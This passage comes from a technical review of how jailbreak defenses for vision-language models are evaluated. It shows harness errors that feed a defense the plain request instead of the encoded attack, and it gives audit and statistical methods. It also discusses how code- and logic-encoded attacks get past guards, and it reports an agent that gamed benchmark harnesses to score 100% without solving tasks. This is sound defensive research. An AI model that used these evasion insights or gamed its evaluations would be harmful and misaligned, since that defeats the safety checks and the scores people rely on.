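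That exemption may not hold in some of their runs, where the SAGE template was the system message and the attack arrived separately in the user's message. The template still has a slot for the request, and a harness could fill it with q while leaving t in the user's message. The model would then receive the attack together with its plain meaning. This would be the same kind of error as the granted protocol, although it falls outside Zhang and colleagues' definition because the target model's own input would change. An auditor should check what fills the slot whenever SAGE is a system message.

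A correctly filled slot can still give the defense no information about the attack. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the attack was in an image, and the SAGE slot held only the accompanying text, a fixed sentence pointing to the image. The run was deployable, and the model complied with the attack.

The table gives the slots for all four defenses, as Zhang and colleagues implemented them.

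| Defense and call | Deployable protocol | Granted protocol | What else the call receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard: verdict | t | q | i, if the guard accepts images |
| ECSO: initial answer | t | t | i |
| ECSO: harm check | t | q | i and the initial answer |
| ECSO: caption | t | q | i |
| ECSO: rewritten answer | t | q | the caption, but no image |
| SemanticSmooth: rewriting | t | t | the rewriting instruction |
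| SemanticSmooth: internal judge | t | q | one candidate answer |
| SAGE: wrapped request | t | undefined | the safety instructions |

Text can also pass from one model call to the next. If the model sees q when it writes a caption, the caption may repeat part of q, and ECSO inserts that caption into the prompt for the rewritten answer. Part of q can therefore reach that prompt even if the harness puts t in the final slot. An auditor has to trace every output that is later used as an input.

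### One defense, three implementations

Implementations of the same defense can have different slots. In Ji and colleagues' formula for SemanticSmooth, the internal judge takes only the response. The judge prompt they print for measuring attack success also contains the response but not the request. A defense built this way has no slot for q. Zhang and colleagues' implementation has a query slot, so their measurements of what happens when q fills it may not apply to other implementations.

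PandaGuard, another open-source harness, has a third version. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm* (Floyed, 2024) credits an earlier smoothing defense, SmoothLLM, but uses six of the seven rewriting operations that Ji and colleagues describe. It rewrites the last message of the conversation three times by default and collects the target model's answers. It counts an answer as a refusal if the answer contains any of 13 phrases, such as "I cannot". The vote does not depend on the request, and the only text the function accepts is the conversation. The recorded request could enter only as the user's message, where it would replace the attack.

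The configuration is also a poor guide to what happened in a run. Under the default setting for the rewriting operation, "random", the defense chooses one operation the first time it runs and overwrites the setting with that choice. It then uses the same operation for every later copy and request until someone creates a new instance. A results file that reported "random" would match the configuration but wrongly suggest that the defense made a new choice each time.

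A smaller bug affects the record of the attack. The code copies the list of messages before inserting each rewritten text, but the copies share the same underlying message. Inserting the rewrite overwrites the attacker's text in the original conversation, which the function then returns. Unless the caller has kept its own copy, a log made afterwards contains the last rewrite where t should be. An auditor comparing that log with the benchmark would find a text that matches neither q nor t. The harness needs to save t before the defense runs.

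### The released code that Zhang and colleagues read

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same hazard in code they had not written. They describe four cases:

| Code | Where the plain request is | What the defense reads |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark | next to the text the attacker sends, with nothing marking which is which | depends on the harness that loads the records |
| ETA, a defense for vision-language models | next to the attacker's text, in the records for one attack | the attacker's text; no code reads the plain field |
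| MLLM-Protector, a defense with an output detector | not described | the target model's output |
| A jailbreak detector by Xu and colleagues (2024) | in its own field, with documentation of the difference | the model input |

MM-SafetyBench is the most at risk of a mismatch, because anyone who writes a harness for it must choose between two neighboring fields without guidance. ETA is currently correct, but one added line could make it incorrect. MLLM-Protector's detector has no prompt slot through which to receive q. Xu and colleagues already do roughly what Zhang and colleagues recommend.

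Zhang and colleagues say they read four further harnesses and "the benchmark itself", which makes five code bases. Their main text and the fuller account in their supplement both describe only four, so readers can't assess the fifth result. The preprint doesn't make clear which code base is missing. If "the benchmark" is MM-SafetyBench, they left out one of the harnesses. If they count MM-SafetyBench as a harness, the benchmark is probably *HarmBench*, which supplied their requests, and they give no finding for it.

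The preprint's abstract also overstates what those results have in common by saying that the audit found "the same structural gap" as in ECSO's reference implementation, which has a single prompt field. MM-SafetyBench and ETA instead record two texts, which creates a risk of choosing the wrong one. The detector by Xu and colleagues has neither problem. Zhang and colleagues claim less in the body of the preprint. They document only one inflated result, their own evaluation of ECSO on commercial models, where using the wrong text made the defense look up to 60 percentage points better.

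Parts of the audit match other sources. Gou and colleagues independently describe MM-SafetyBench as having both innocuous texts with harmful images and text-only questions, and they describe MLLM-Protector as a detector combined with a component that cleans up outputs. These descriptions don't confirm how the fields are labeled or which lines of code read them, so the preprint is the only source for those details.

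### Whether faithful porting causes the error

Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to ECSO's reference implementation. They write that it builds every stage from one prompt field, which can't represent the difference between what the attacker sent and what the benchmark records. They conclude that "faithful porting supplies the grant silently", meaning that a programmer who copies ECSO accurately into a new harness will give it the recorded request without noticing.

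This conclusion doesn't follow from a single field. If all four calls read the same field and the harness fills it with t, every call is deployable. If the harness fills it with q, the first call also receives q, so there is no encoded attack to defend against. The granted protocol requires t in the first call and q in the later ones. To provide both, a port has to add a second field or encode the request for the first call only, and either change departs from the original.

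A weaker version of the claim seems right. Someone who adds encoded attacks to a copy of ECSO has two texts and three slots to fill, and the original code offers no guidance because it was written for only one text. The name of the slot may even suggest the wrong text. Gou and colleagues call it "Original query", apparently to distinguish the user's text from the templates around it, but in a harness that encodes requests, the same words would naturally mean the request before encoding. This is a guess about how the mistake happened, but it would explain how a careful programmer could make it. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that advising programmers to be careful is not enough.

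A written definition can supply the missing guidance. Under the one in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a defense that preprocesses inputs receives the adversarial text and image. A programmer following it would know to put t in all three ECSO slots. But a harness's documentation could include this definition while its code still read q.

### Checking the prompts that the harness sent

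Zhang and colleagues found, when comparing their own runs, that a run's configuration was not enough to identify the experiment. Two runs had identical defense configurations, but one also had a system message that the harness stored elsewhere. Two folders with the same step name held different inputs. One had the attack text only in the image, and the other also had it outside the image. Grouping runs by these labels produced apparent changes of 43, 44 and 51 points between collection dates, which were actually differences between experimental conditions.

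The full text of each call is much better evidence, provided the harness logs it immediately before sending. For each slot in each request, the auditor removes the fixed template and compares the remaining text with q and t. A match with t on every request is evidence that the run is deployable. A match with q, where q and t differ, shows a grant. If the text matches neither, the defense may have legitimately produced it, for example by paraphrasing, or it may belong to another request, so someone has to inspect it.

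The comparison needs attacks that change the request throughout. Some attacks only append characters to the request, so t contains all of q. Searching a slot for q would then flag a correct harness as faulty, and checking whether the slot begins with q would give the same result whether the slot held q or t. Comparing the complete strings avoids both problems.

Zhang and colleagues give a real example of a shortened comparison going wrong. They wanted to confirm where the attack text was in an experiment with SAGE. In one possible design, the text is in the user's message and an image repeats it. In another, the text is only in the image, and the message is a fixed sentence. These designs should leave different traces in 100 stored messages:

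| Design | Distinct messages, comparing full text | Distinct messages, comparing only the start |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the message and the image | 100 | 1 |
| Text only in the image | 1 | 1 |

The start of the message can't show whether the attack text is present, because both encodings begin with a long introduction that is the same for every request. An evaluator who intended to move the text into the image, and checked only the opening characters, would find one distinct message and conclude that the move had worked, even though all 100 attack texts could still be in the messages. Zhang and colleagues compared the full strings and found 100 distinct messages for each encoding, none of them the fixed sentence, and an image with every one.

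Their count establishes which channel held the text, but checking a slot requires matching its contents to the right t for each request. Counting distinct values is not enough. One hundred recorded requests are also 100 distinct texts, so a guard's slot could pass that check while holding q throughout. It could also pass with each request's text shifted by one position, so that the guard receives one attack and the target model receives another.

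Comparing outputs is a weaker substitute for inspecting the prompts. To show that SemanticSmooth's query slot was connected, Zhang and colleagues compared its responses under the two protocols and found that 96 of 100 changed on InternVL3 and all 100 on Pixtral. This is consistent with a working slot, but some responses would probably change even if the slot did nothing. SemanticSmooth, as Ji and colleagues describe it, picks its answer at random from the majority, and model outputs can also vary between runs. Repeating one protocol would show how many responses change for these reasons, and reading the judge's prompts would show directly whether the slot was connected.

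If nobody saved the prompts, an auditor can plant markers to find leaks. The auditor copies a few records, keeps the stored attack text, and replaces every other text field with a different harmless sentence or label. The recorded request might become "Explain how to fold a paper boat", and the category "Origami". The auditor then runs the defense with a dummy model in place of the real one, logs the prompts, and searches them for the markers. A marker in the final judge's prompt is expected, but a marker in any of the defense's calls is a leak, and its wording identifies the field. The harness must load the stored attack text rather than regenerate it, or the marker for q will appear in t as well.

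For ECSO, the dummy model should answer "yes" to the harm check, and the input should include an image. Otherwise, the defense will stop before it fills the last two slots. When asked for a caption, the dummy should repeat part of its prompt so that text passed from one call to the next remains visible. The test only finds text that the code copies. A real model could paraphrase the recorded request, and only a person reading the prompts is likely to notice.

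Researchers have started to automate a related audit for benchmarks that test AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes work at the University of California, Berkeley, including BenchJack, a scanner for weaknesses in such benchmarks. The team audited eight benchmarks, and an agent built to exploit them scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving any tasks. The team attributes this to poor isolation between the evaluation and the system it tests. There the agent exploits the harness, whereas a jailbreak harness can give the recorded request to a defense that is behaving normally. A scanner for that error would have to trace text from the benchmark record into each call, and it would need a description of the deployed system to determine which texts belong there.

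## Running the same defense with and without the extra text

Reading the code can show that the recorded request reaches a defense, but not how much it changes the score. The request makes no detectable difference for one defense, but lowers the attack success rate from 48% to 1% for another. An evaluator who finds q in a slot therefore has to measure its effect by running the defense twice, with different text in its slots each time, and running the target model once with no defense.

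### The paired experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on WildGuard, ECSO and SemanticSmooth. They used two open-weight target models, InternVL3 and Pixtral, and two encodings. One presents the request as a programming task ("code" below), and the other restates it as a problem in formal logic ("logic"). Each combination of model, encoding, defense and protocol covered 100 *HarmBench* requests. The procedure has five steps:

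1. Encode each recorded request once and store the result, t.
2. Send the stored attacks to the target model with no defense.
3. Send them again with the defense in place and t in every slot (the deployable protocol).
4. Repeat step 3 with q in the slots instead (the granted protocol).
5. Score every response against q with the same judge.

Each request should be encoded only once, because a language model writes the logic version and may word it differently the next time. If each run had its own encodings, one set might be more effective, and the difference between steps 3 and 4 could then reflect the wording as well as the slots. The target model's settings must also stay the same. If the judge fails to score a request in one run, the evaluator should drop that request from both, as Zhang and colleagues did the one time this happened in their hosted-model repeat.

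Without step 2, the two defended runs can show what the extra text adds but not whether the defense works. If the attack success rate is 50% in both runs, the defense might have halved it or had no effect. A defense can also increase attack success. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, every single-turn defense did so in at least one case, and the largest effect in the study was an increase.

The undefended run has to use the same kind of input as the defended one. ECSO does nothing without an image, so Zhang and colleagues gave every attack on it the same unrelated picture of a line of text describing a mountain landscape. The baseline for ECSO is the undefended model with that picture attached. WildGuard and SemanticSmooth received only text, so they need a text-only baseline.

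An evaluator can also run both protocols on undisguised requests as a control. For these requests q and t are the same, so any gap between the two scores comes from variation between runs and shows roughly how large a gap to ignore.

### Grant inflation in three defenses

With WildGuard in front of InternVL3, the code attack succeeded on 48% of requests when the guard received t and on 1% when it received q. The grant inflation, which is the deployable attack success rate (ASR) minus the granted ASR, is therefore 48 − 1 = 47 points. The full grid gives ASR in percent and inflation in points.

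| Defense and protocol | InternVL3, code | InternVL3, logic | Pixtral, code | Pixtral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, text only | 57 | 39 | 60 | 51 |
| No defense, with picture | 50 | 50 | 53 | 43 |
| WildGuard, deployable | 48 | 25 | 44 | 31 |
| WildGuard, granted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **WildGuard, inflation** | **47** | **24** | **43** | **30** |
| ECSO, deployable | 48 | 43 | 52 | 47 |
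| ECSO, granted | 12 | 26 | 29 | 35 |
| **ECSO, inflation** | **36** | **17** | **23** | **12** |
| SemanticSmooth, deployable | 2 | 30 | 2 | 47 |
| SemanticSmooth, granted | 3 | 33 | 3 | 49 |
| **SemanticSmooth, inflation** | **−1** | **−3** | **−1** | **−2** |

WildGuard's granted score is 1% in every column, so its inflation depends almost entirely on how well each attack works under the deployable protocol. More effective attacks produce more inflation, so the inflation figure reflects the attack as well as the defense.

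SemanticSmooth shows no detectable inflation, either for code, where almost no attack succeeds, or for logic, where 30% to 49% do and scores therefore had room to move. With q, its internal judge often picks a different answer from those already written, but the new choice is rarely more or less harmful.

The error can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong defense. Under the granted protocol, WildGuard beats SemanticSmooth on code attacks by 1% to 3%. Under the deployable protocol, SemanticSmooth lets through 2% of those attacks, while WildGuard lets through 44% to 48%.

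### Testing whether a gap could be chance

Two runs on the same 100 requests rarely produce identical results, even when the slots make no difference, because model outputs vary. Zhang and colleagues used the exact McNemar test to check whether each gap was larger than this variation would explain. The test relies on both runs containing the same requests.

Requests with the same verdict in both runs provide no information about the difference, so the test sets them aside. Let b be the number of requests where the attack succeeded only under the deployable protocol, and c the number where it succeeded only under the granted one. For n requests, the inflation in points is 100 × (b − c)/n. If the text in the slots made no difference, each of these b + c requests would be equally likely to fall on either side, as in a series of coin tosses. The p-value is the probability of a split at least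 as uneven as the observed one. When b and c differ,

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c),

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. When they are equal, p is 1.

Take an invented example with 20 requests:

| | Granted: attack succeeds | Granted: attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployable: attack succeeds** | 4 | 9 |
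| **Deployable: attack fails** | 1 | 6 |

The deployable rate is 13/20 (65%) and the granted rate is 5/20 (25%), so the inflation is 40 percentage points. Ten requests changed verdict, nine in one direction and one in the other. The p-value is 2 × (1 + 10)/1024, or about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The two rates would be the same if no attack had succeeded under both protocols, 13 had succeeded only under the deployable one, and 5 had succeeded only under the granted one. The inflation would still be 40 points, but p would be about 0.10. A reader therefore usually can't run the test from the published percentages and needs the verdict for each request under each protocol.

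Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a real example with ten changed verdicts in *Blind, Not Weak*, a related study of guards that decode their input. They doubled the number of rewritten copies that SemanticSmooth makes, from five to ten, and counted a request as broken if any of eleven attacks succeeded. The change protected 4 requests and exposed 6 others (p = 0.75), which is no evidence that the extra copies helped or hurt.

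Sometimes the percentages are extreme enough to establish significance. WildGuard's rates were 48% and 1%, so at most one request can have gone in the unexpected direction, and p must be below 10⁻¹². ECSO's smallest gap, 12 points on Pixtral with logic, was not significant. A gap of 12 requests in 100 misses the 5% threshold only if at least 10 requests went the other way, meaning the attack succeeded only when ECSO had the plain request. That many reversals suggest that ECSO's results vary a lot between runs.

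The grid contains twelve gaps, and with enough tests some will look significant by chance. Zhang and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. All four guard gaps and the three larger ECSO gaps remained significant, but none of the SemanticSmooth gaps did.

### What each defense adds to the undefended model

Inflation measures the error in a score. Someone deciding whether to install the defense also needs to know its benefit, which is the change in attack success compared with the matching undefended run. The next table shows this change, with negative numbers meaning fewer successful attacks. The SemanticSmooth values are differences between rates in the grid.

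| Defense | Protocol | InternVL3, code | InternVL3, logic | Pixtral, code | Pixtral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | deployable | −9 | −14 | −16 | −20 |
| WildGuard | granted | −56 | −38 | −59 | −50 |
| ECSO | deployable | −2 | −7 | −1 | +4 |
| ECSO | granted | −38 | −24 | −24 | −8 |
| SemanticSmooth | deployable | −55 | −9 | −58 | −4 |
| SemanticSmooth | granted | −54 | −6 | −57 | −2 |

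ECSO is the clearest case, with a significant benefit in three of the four columns under the granted protocol and in none under the deployable protocol. An evaluator who put the wrong text in the slots would have reported that ECSO works against these attacks, although the evidence indicates that it does little or nothing.

WildGuard seems to help, though the granted protocol makes its benefit look 2.5 to 6 times as large as it is. Zhang and colleagues describe its deployable benefit as significant in three of four cases, but that is before correcting for the number of tests. They report that only three deployable benefits survive the correction across all three defenses. SemanticSmooth's two large effects on code must be among them, and ECSO has none, so WildGuard can have only one. The corrected evidence is therefore weaker than their main text suggests, but a modest real benefit is likely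 because all four of WildGuard's deployable results are in the same direction.

SemanticSmooth's benefit depends heavily on the encoding but not on the protocol. Rewriting the text breaks the code attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a version that only summarizes on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. It cut the code attack's success rate from 59% to 2%, and when the attack failed, the model discussed the program without carrying out the hidden request. The same version raised the logic attack's success rate from 26% to 42%. A score free of grant inflation can therefore still be a poor predictor of how well the defense works against a different attack.

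### ECSO on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues also tested ECSO on four models they could reach only through the providers' APIs. They compared an attack sent as text alone, where ECSO does nothing, with the same attack plus the unrelated picture, which switches ECSO on. The table gives the change in attack success in points, with a 95% interval for the deployable runs.

| Model | Encoding | Change, granted | 95% interval, deployable |
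|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | code | −43 | −36 to −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | logic | −25 | −15 to +7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | code | −63 | −13 to +7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | logic | −29 | −7 to +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | code | −53 | −27 to −3 |
| GPT-4o mini | logic | −50 | −15 to 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | logic | −24 | −37 to −17 |

All seven changes are significant under the granted protocol, but only three are under the deployable one. The inflation is between 18 and 60 points in six of the seven rows. It is largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with code, where the drop is 63 points under the granted protocol and 3 under the deployable one. The preprint's abstract features this result.

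In the body of the preprint, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in that comparison. They collected the granted runs in May 2026 and the deployable runs in August, and the provider may have changed the model in between. The August runs also allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, four times the earlier limit. The difference between −63 and −3 is therefore not a paired comparison, although each change from text to picture is.

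They therefore repeated four of the seven rows with both protocols in a single collection period, using the same stored attacks. The deployable change for Flash-Lite with code was now −11 points, from 65% to 54%, and still not significant. The granted change stayed within 3 points of its earlier value, which puts the inflation at about 49 points instead of 60. For GPT-4o mini with code, the deployable benefit grew from 15 to 28 points, and the inflation fell from 38 to 23. Across the four rows, the inflation ranged from 23 to 49 points. The repeat confirms that the inflation is large, but −11 is a better figure than −3 for the deployable change for Flash-Lite with code.

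The picture could also have changed the models' behavior. In the same repeat, attaching it to the undefended models changed attack success by −4 to +6 points, and none of the changes were significant. ECSO is therefore the more likely cause of the large granted drops on these two models.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the exception. ECSO lowered its attack success by 24 points under the granted protocol and by 27 under the deployable one, so there was no inflation. The model may have understood the encoded request well enough that the plain version added nothing, but nobody has tested this. The picture may also explain part of the drop, because it lowered the undefended model's attack success from 47% to 38% in the May runs. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that every defense with q in its slots has an inflated score.

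The table has seven rows because three other combinations had no usable comparison. Two were lost because Google withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash before the deployable runs. In the third, Anthropic's filter returned empty responses to 82–93% of the code attacks on Claude, so the attack success rate was already zero and ECSO could not lower it.

### Repeating the grid

Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole grid for the two open-weight models a day or two after the first collection. Before starting, they chose to compare the inflation, because a change in the target model that affects both protocols equally cancels out of it.

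The median change across the twelve gaps was 3 points. The guard's inflation fell in three cases, from 47 to 44 points, from 24 to 21 and from 30 to 24, and stayed at 43 in the fourth. SemanticSmooth's gaps stayed within 8 points of zero, although two changed sign. Three of the ECSO gaps moved by at most 4 points, but the fourth, on Pixtral with code, fell from 23 to 10.

That drop matters because the 23-point result was highly significant in the first collection. The McNemar test accounts for differences between requests within one pair of runs, but not for how the result varies between collections. A single ECSO figure may be wrong by about half, although the order of the three defenses stayed the same. The same team ran both collections with the same code, so the repeat would not reveal a mistake in the harness.

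An earlier case shows that the inflation can also be barely visible in a summary score. It comes from *Blind, Not Weak*, whose twelve authors include all ten from the protocol study. While checking their code before submitting that paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their harness had given ECSO and SemanticSmooth the recorded request. They fixed the error and reran the affected tests. The attack success rates changed by between −4 and +7 points, and the defenses looked weaker than before in three of the four comparisons.

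The small change probably reflects how they scored the attacks. A request counted as broken if any of eleven attacks worked on it, so blocking a few more attacks seldom changed whether it counted as broken. Five of the eleven were also text-only, so ECSO's slots went unused. Measuring inflation separately for each attack avoids both problems.

### Which ECSO call produces the effect

The three defenses differ in too many ways for the grid to show why their inflation differs. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside ECSO by putting q in one of its three slots at a time and leaving t in the other two. Before the runs, they registered a prediction that the harm check would matter most, since it decides whether ECSO steps in. These are the attack success rates in percent:

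| Slot that holds q | InternVL3, code | InternVL3, logic | Pixtral, code | Pixtral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployable) | 48 | 43 | 52 | 47 |
| Harm check | 45 | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| Caption | 43 | 48 | 45 | 47 |
| Rewritten answer | 30 | 49 | 26 | 44 |
| All three (granted) | 12 | 26 | 29 | 35 |

The prediction was wrong. Putting q in the harm check alone changed attack success by only 3 or 4 points, sometimes increasing it, and the change was never significant. Putting q in the prompt for the rewritten answer lowered attack success by 18 points on InternVL3 and 26 on Pixtral, both with the code encoding. These were the only significant results of the twelve single-slot results, before or after correction.

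Given this result, ECSO's score seems to be inflated under the granted protocol because the target model receives a plain harmful request in place of the disguised one, with an instruction to be harmless, and refuses it. The higher score would then not mean that ECSO detects more harmful answers when it is given the real request. In one of the preprint's worked examples, the last prompt contained a caption about a mountain landscape and an undisguised question about making a truck emit black smoke. The model declined to answer without ECSO having to detect the attack.

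The preprint's supplement conflicts with this explanation, stating that the attack "the model finally answers is byte-identical in both arms". That is true of ECSO's first call, but not of the call that writes the replacement answer. According to the main text, the grant replaces the attack in the prompt that the model finally answers. The templates support the main text, so the supplement's claim should cover only the first call. In the paired experiment, the evaluator therefore holds fixed what the attacker sends, but not everything the target model receives.

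The abstract's claim that the harm check "contributes nothing" is stronger than the test supports, because the calls depend on each other. ECSO writes a new answer only if the harm check flags the first one, so q in the last slot can't help with a request that the check has let through. Putting q in the harm check may lead it to flag more requests, but ECSO then rewrites those answers from t, and the new answers may still be harmful. Each change could therefore have a larger effect when combined with the other.

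The results are consistent with this. On InternVL3 with code, the three single-slot drops add up to 26 points, but filling all three slots together produced a drop of 36. With logic, each slot alone raised attack success slightly, while all three together lowered it by 17 points. Some of this may be variation between runs, especially on Pixtral, where the full effect fell by half in the repeat. Running ECSO with q in every slot except one would show which slots the full effect depends on.

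### The granted protocol as a ceiling

An evaluator who labels the granted protocol openly can legitimately use it to estimate how well a defense would work if every attack were first decoded perfectly. Attack success against WildGuard would fall to about 1%. Nearly all of its failures under the deployable protocol therefore come from the disguise, so a developer would gain more from decoding than from training the guard on more plain requests. For SemanticSmooth, telling the internal judge what the attacker meant would be wasted effort. An evaluator can't distinguish these two cases using the deployable protocol alone.

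Real decoders fall well short of this ceiling on some attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a defense in which the target model transcribes any image and restates the request in plain language. The guard classifies the restatement, and if it passes, the target model answers the original input. To measure how well the models decoded the attacks, they had a judge compare each restatement with the recorded request. InternVL3's restatements conveyed the original request for 3% of the code attacks and 12% of the logic attacks, and Qwen2.5-VL's did so for 4% and 18%.

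Adding the decoder to WildGuard helped against the logic attack but not the code attack. On Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered the logic attack's success rate from 14% to 4%, close to the 1% that the granted protocol gave on the other two models. A restatement that loses the details may still sound harmful enough for the guard to block it. The code attack's success rate was 45% without the decoder and 46% with it, so reporting 1% for that attack would have greatly understated its success.

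A poor decoder can make a defense worse, and a ceiling does not show this risk. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the code attacks on Qwen2.5-VL in their original form but only 21% after decoding, because the restatements had lost what the guard detected. The attack's success rate rose from 2% to 49%.

This case also shows that the ceiling applies only to a defense that decodes the input and then classifies the result with the same guard. A guard that reads both the original and the decoded version has more information and might catch requests that look acceptable in plain language. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested this, counting a request as broken if any of the eleven attacks succeeded. On Qwen2.5-VL, the share of requests broken was 77% with WildGuard alone, 68% with the decoder added, and 43% when WildGuard also checked the text from before decoding.

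The improvement came with many more refusals of harmless requests, which a granted run on harmful requests does not measure. On a set of harmless requests chosen to be difficult, the undefended model refused 26%. The rate was 48% with WildGuard, 62% with the decoder added and 83% with both checks. The decoding defense also needed 2.2 times as many calls to the target model as the guard alone. An evaluator who publishes a granted score as a ceiling should report the deployable and undefended scores beside it, and run harmless requests through the same disguises to find out how often a defense with perfect decoding would refuse ordinary users.

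## Separating the guard's refusals from the model's

When a system has a guard, either the guard can block a request or the target model can receive it and decline. Neither the attack success rate nor the total number of refusals shows which of the two refused. When Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to InternVL3 as images, the system refused all 100 with GuardReasoner-VL in front and 91 with WildGuard. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of them, but WildGuard, which can't read images, blocked none. A buyer who saw only the totals would think the two guards were about equally good.

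### Counting the two kinds of refusal

An evaluator who runs the guard can separate the refusals using responses that the harness has already stored:

1. Count the responses that exactly match the guard's fixed block message. Call this number G.
2. Give the remaining responses to a refusal judge, a model that decides whether each one is a refusal. Call the number of refusals R.
3. Calculate the *guard share*, G / (G + R).

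The two counts can't overlap, because a block replaces the model's answer and the model never runs.

The match has to be exact because models and guards refuse in similar words. If the block message were "Sorry, I can't help with that request", a similarity score or a comparison of opening words would probably also match a model's "Sorry, I can't help with that". In the image example, loose matching could have counted up to 91 of the model's refusals as WildGuard blocks. Subtracting the undefended model's refusals from the defended system's total doesn't work either. InternVL3 refused 75 of the image requests with no guard and 91 behind WildGuard, so subtraction would attribute 16 refusals to WildGuard even though all 91 came from the model.

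Exact matching can still go wrong if the guard has several messages, if later code trims the text, or if the model happens to write the same sentence. Logging the guard's verdict when it is made avoids these problems. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for protecting AI agents, logs the decision for every interaction. The paper also warns that block rates are not error rates, which require labeled examples to measure. Outside observers see only a system's behavior, so they have to estimate which refusals came from the guard and which from the model, as *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) does.

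### One guard with very different shares

WildGuard screened requests to InternVL3. With the code encoding, it blocked 28 of 100 requests when it read what the attacker sent, and the model refused 34 of the remaining 72. The guard's share of all refusals was therefore 28/62, or 45%. When the guard read the recorded requests instead, it blocked 98 and the model refused one of the other two, for a guard share of 98/99, or 99%. When the request was in an image, the guard blocked nothing, so its share was 0%.

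| What WildGuard read | Target and encoding | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded attack | InternVL3, code | 28 | 34 | 45% |
| Encoded attack | InternVL3, logic | 30 | 44 | 41% |
| Encoded attack | Pixtral, code | 28 | 35 | 44% |
| Encoded attack | Pixtral, logic | 30 | 43 | 41% |
| Recorded request behind the attack | all four combinations | 98 | about 1 | 99% |
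| Fixed sentence, with the request in an image | InternVL3, none | 0 | 91 | 0% |
| Fixed sentence, with the request in an image | Pixtral, none | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| Plain request as text | both targets, none | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A results table could plausibly describe the 41–45% and 99% settings identically, since they differ only in what fills the guard's slot. Zhang and colleagues say it would describe the 0% setting the same way too, but that result comes from plain requests in images, and most tables would at least name the attack. The closest comparison is the same requests sent as text, where the share is 100%.

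In the supplement's own counts, giving the guard the recorded request raises the total number of refusals for InternVL3 with code from 62 to 99. This contradicts the supplement's claim that the total stays nearly the same. With the recorded request, the guard blocks inputs that the model would have refused anyway, but also many that would otherwise have got past both the guard and the model.

Zhang and colleagues devised the analysis after collecting the first set of data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. They then registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of conditions, and both held. The shares were also similar in the second collection, at 40–46% for encoded attacks and 99% with the recorded request.

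### Responses that refuse and comply

A refusal count doesn't show what happened to the other requests, so Zhang and colleagues place every response in one of five categories. They use the exact match to identify blocks and separate judges to assess harm and refusal. The table gives the counts per 100 requests when WildGuard received the encoded attack.

| Outcome | InternVL3, code | InternVL3, logic | Pixtral, code | Pixtral, logic |
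|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard block | 28 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Model refusal, not harmful | 21 | 39 | 21 | 36 |
| Both refusal and harmful | 13 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Harmful, no refusal | 35 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Neither | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

The "neither" row contains evasive, irrelevant or unhelpful answers. The "both" row exists because a model can decline a request and then partly fulfil it. The two judges test the same response for different things, so both can return a positive result. This happened in 259 of 5,000 responses (5.2%). The overlap is larger where the attacks are most effective, at 13 or 14 responses in 100 with the code encoding.

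Ignoring the overlap produces impossible results. For InternVL3 with code, the attack success rate is 13 + 35 = 48%, and the system refused 62 requests. Calculating the "neither" count as 100 − 48 − 62 gives −10, because it subtracts the 13 responses in the "both" row twice.

These 13 responses also affect the guard share. Zhang and colleagues count them as model refusals, for a total of 34. An evaluator who excludes refusals that go on to help the attacker would count only 21, and the guard share would rise to 28/49, or 57%. The share would also be 57% for Pixtral with code, while the two logic shares would rise to 43% and 45%. For the code encoding, then, the preprint's conclusion that the guard produces a minority of the refusals depends on counting partial compliance as refusal.

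Errors by the refusal judge add more uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge label the same responses again, the counts changed by at most one point, but this shows only that the judge is consistent. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that five guard models that also label refusals recognized 99% of refusals on average, but mistook 14% of compliant responses for refusals. If Zhang and colleagues' judge had the same error rates, about 28 of the 34 apparent refusals would remain after correction, and the guard share would be close to 50%. Their judge is a different model and may be more accurate, so this calculation only indicates how much such errors could matter.

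### Blocks and harms prevented

In the InternVL3 case with code, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 requests, but the attack success rate fell only from 57% without a defense to 48%. A block prevents harm only if the model would have given a harmful answer. If the 72 requests that got through had the same outcomes in both runs, 9 of the 28 blocks prevented a harmful answer and the other 19 stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. The actual split may differ because model outputs vary between runs.

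The guard share doesn't track this benefit. Across the four combinations with encoded attacks, the share stays between 41% and 45%, while the reduction in attack success ranges from 9 to 20 points. Llama Guard 3 provides a more extreme case. It blocked the same number of plain text requests in front of both targets:

| Target | Blocks by Llama Guard 3 | Guard share | Attack success without guard | With guard |
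|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Pixtral | 81 | 89% | 45% | 9% |

On InternVL3, the guard produced most of the refusals but had no measurable effect on harm, because the model already refused 96 of the 100 requests by itself. On Pixtral, which refused only 14 by itself, the same blocks prevented a lot of harm. A guard can therefore account for nearly all refusals without being useful, and a system can be safe even if its guard accounts for none of them.

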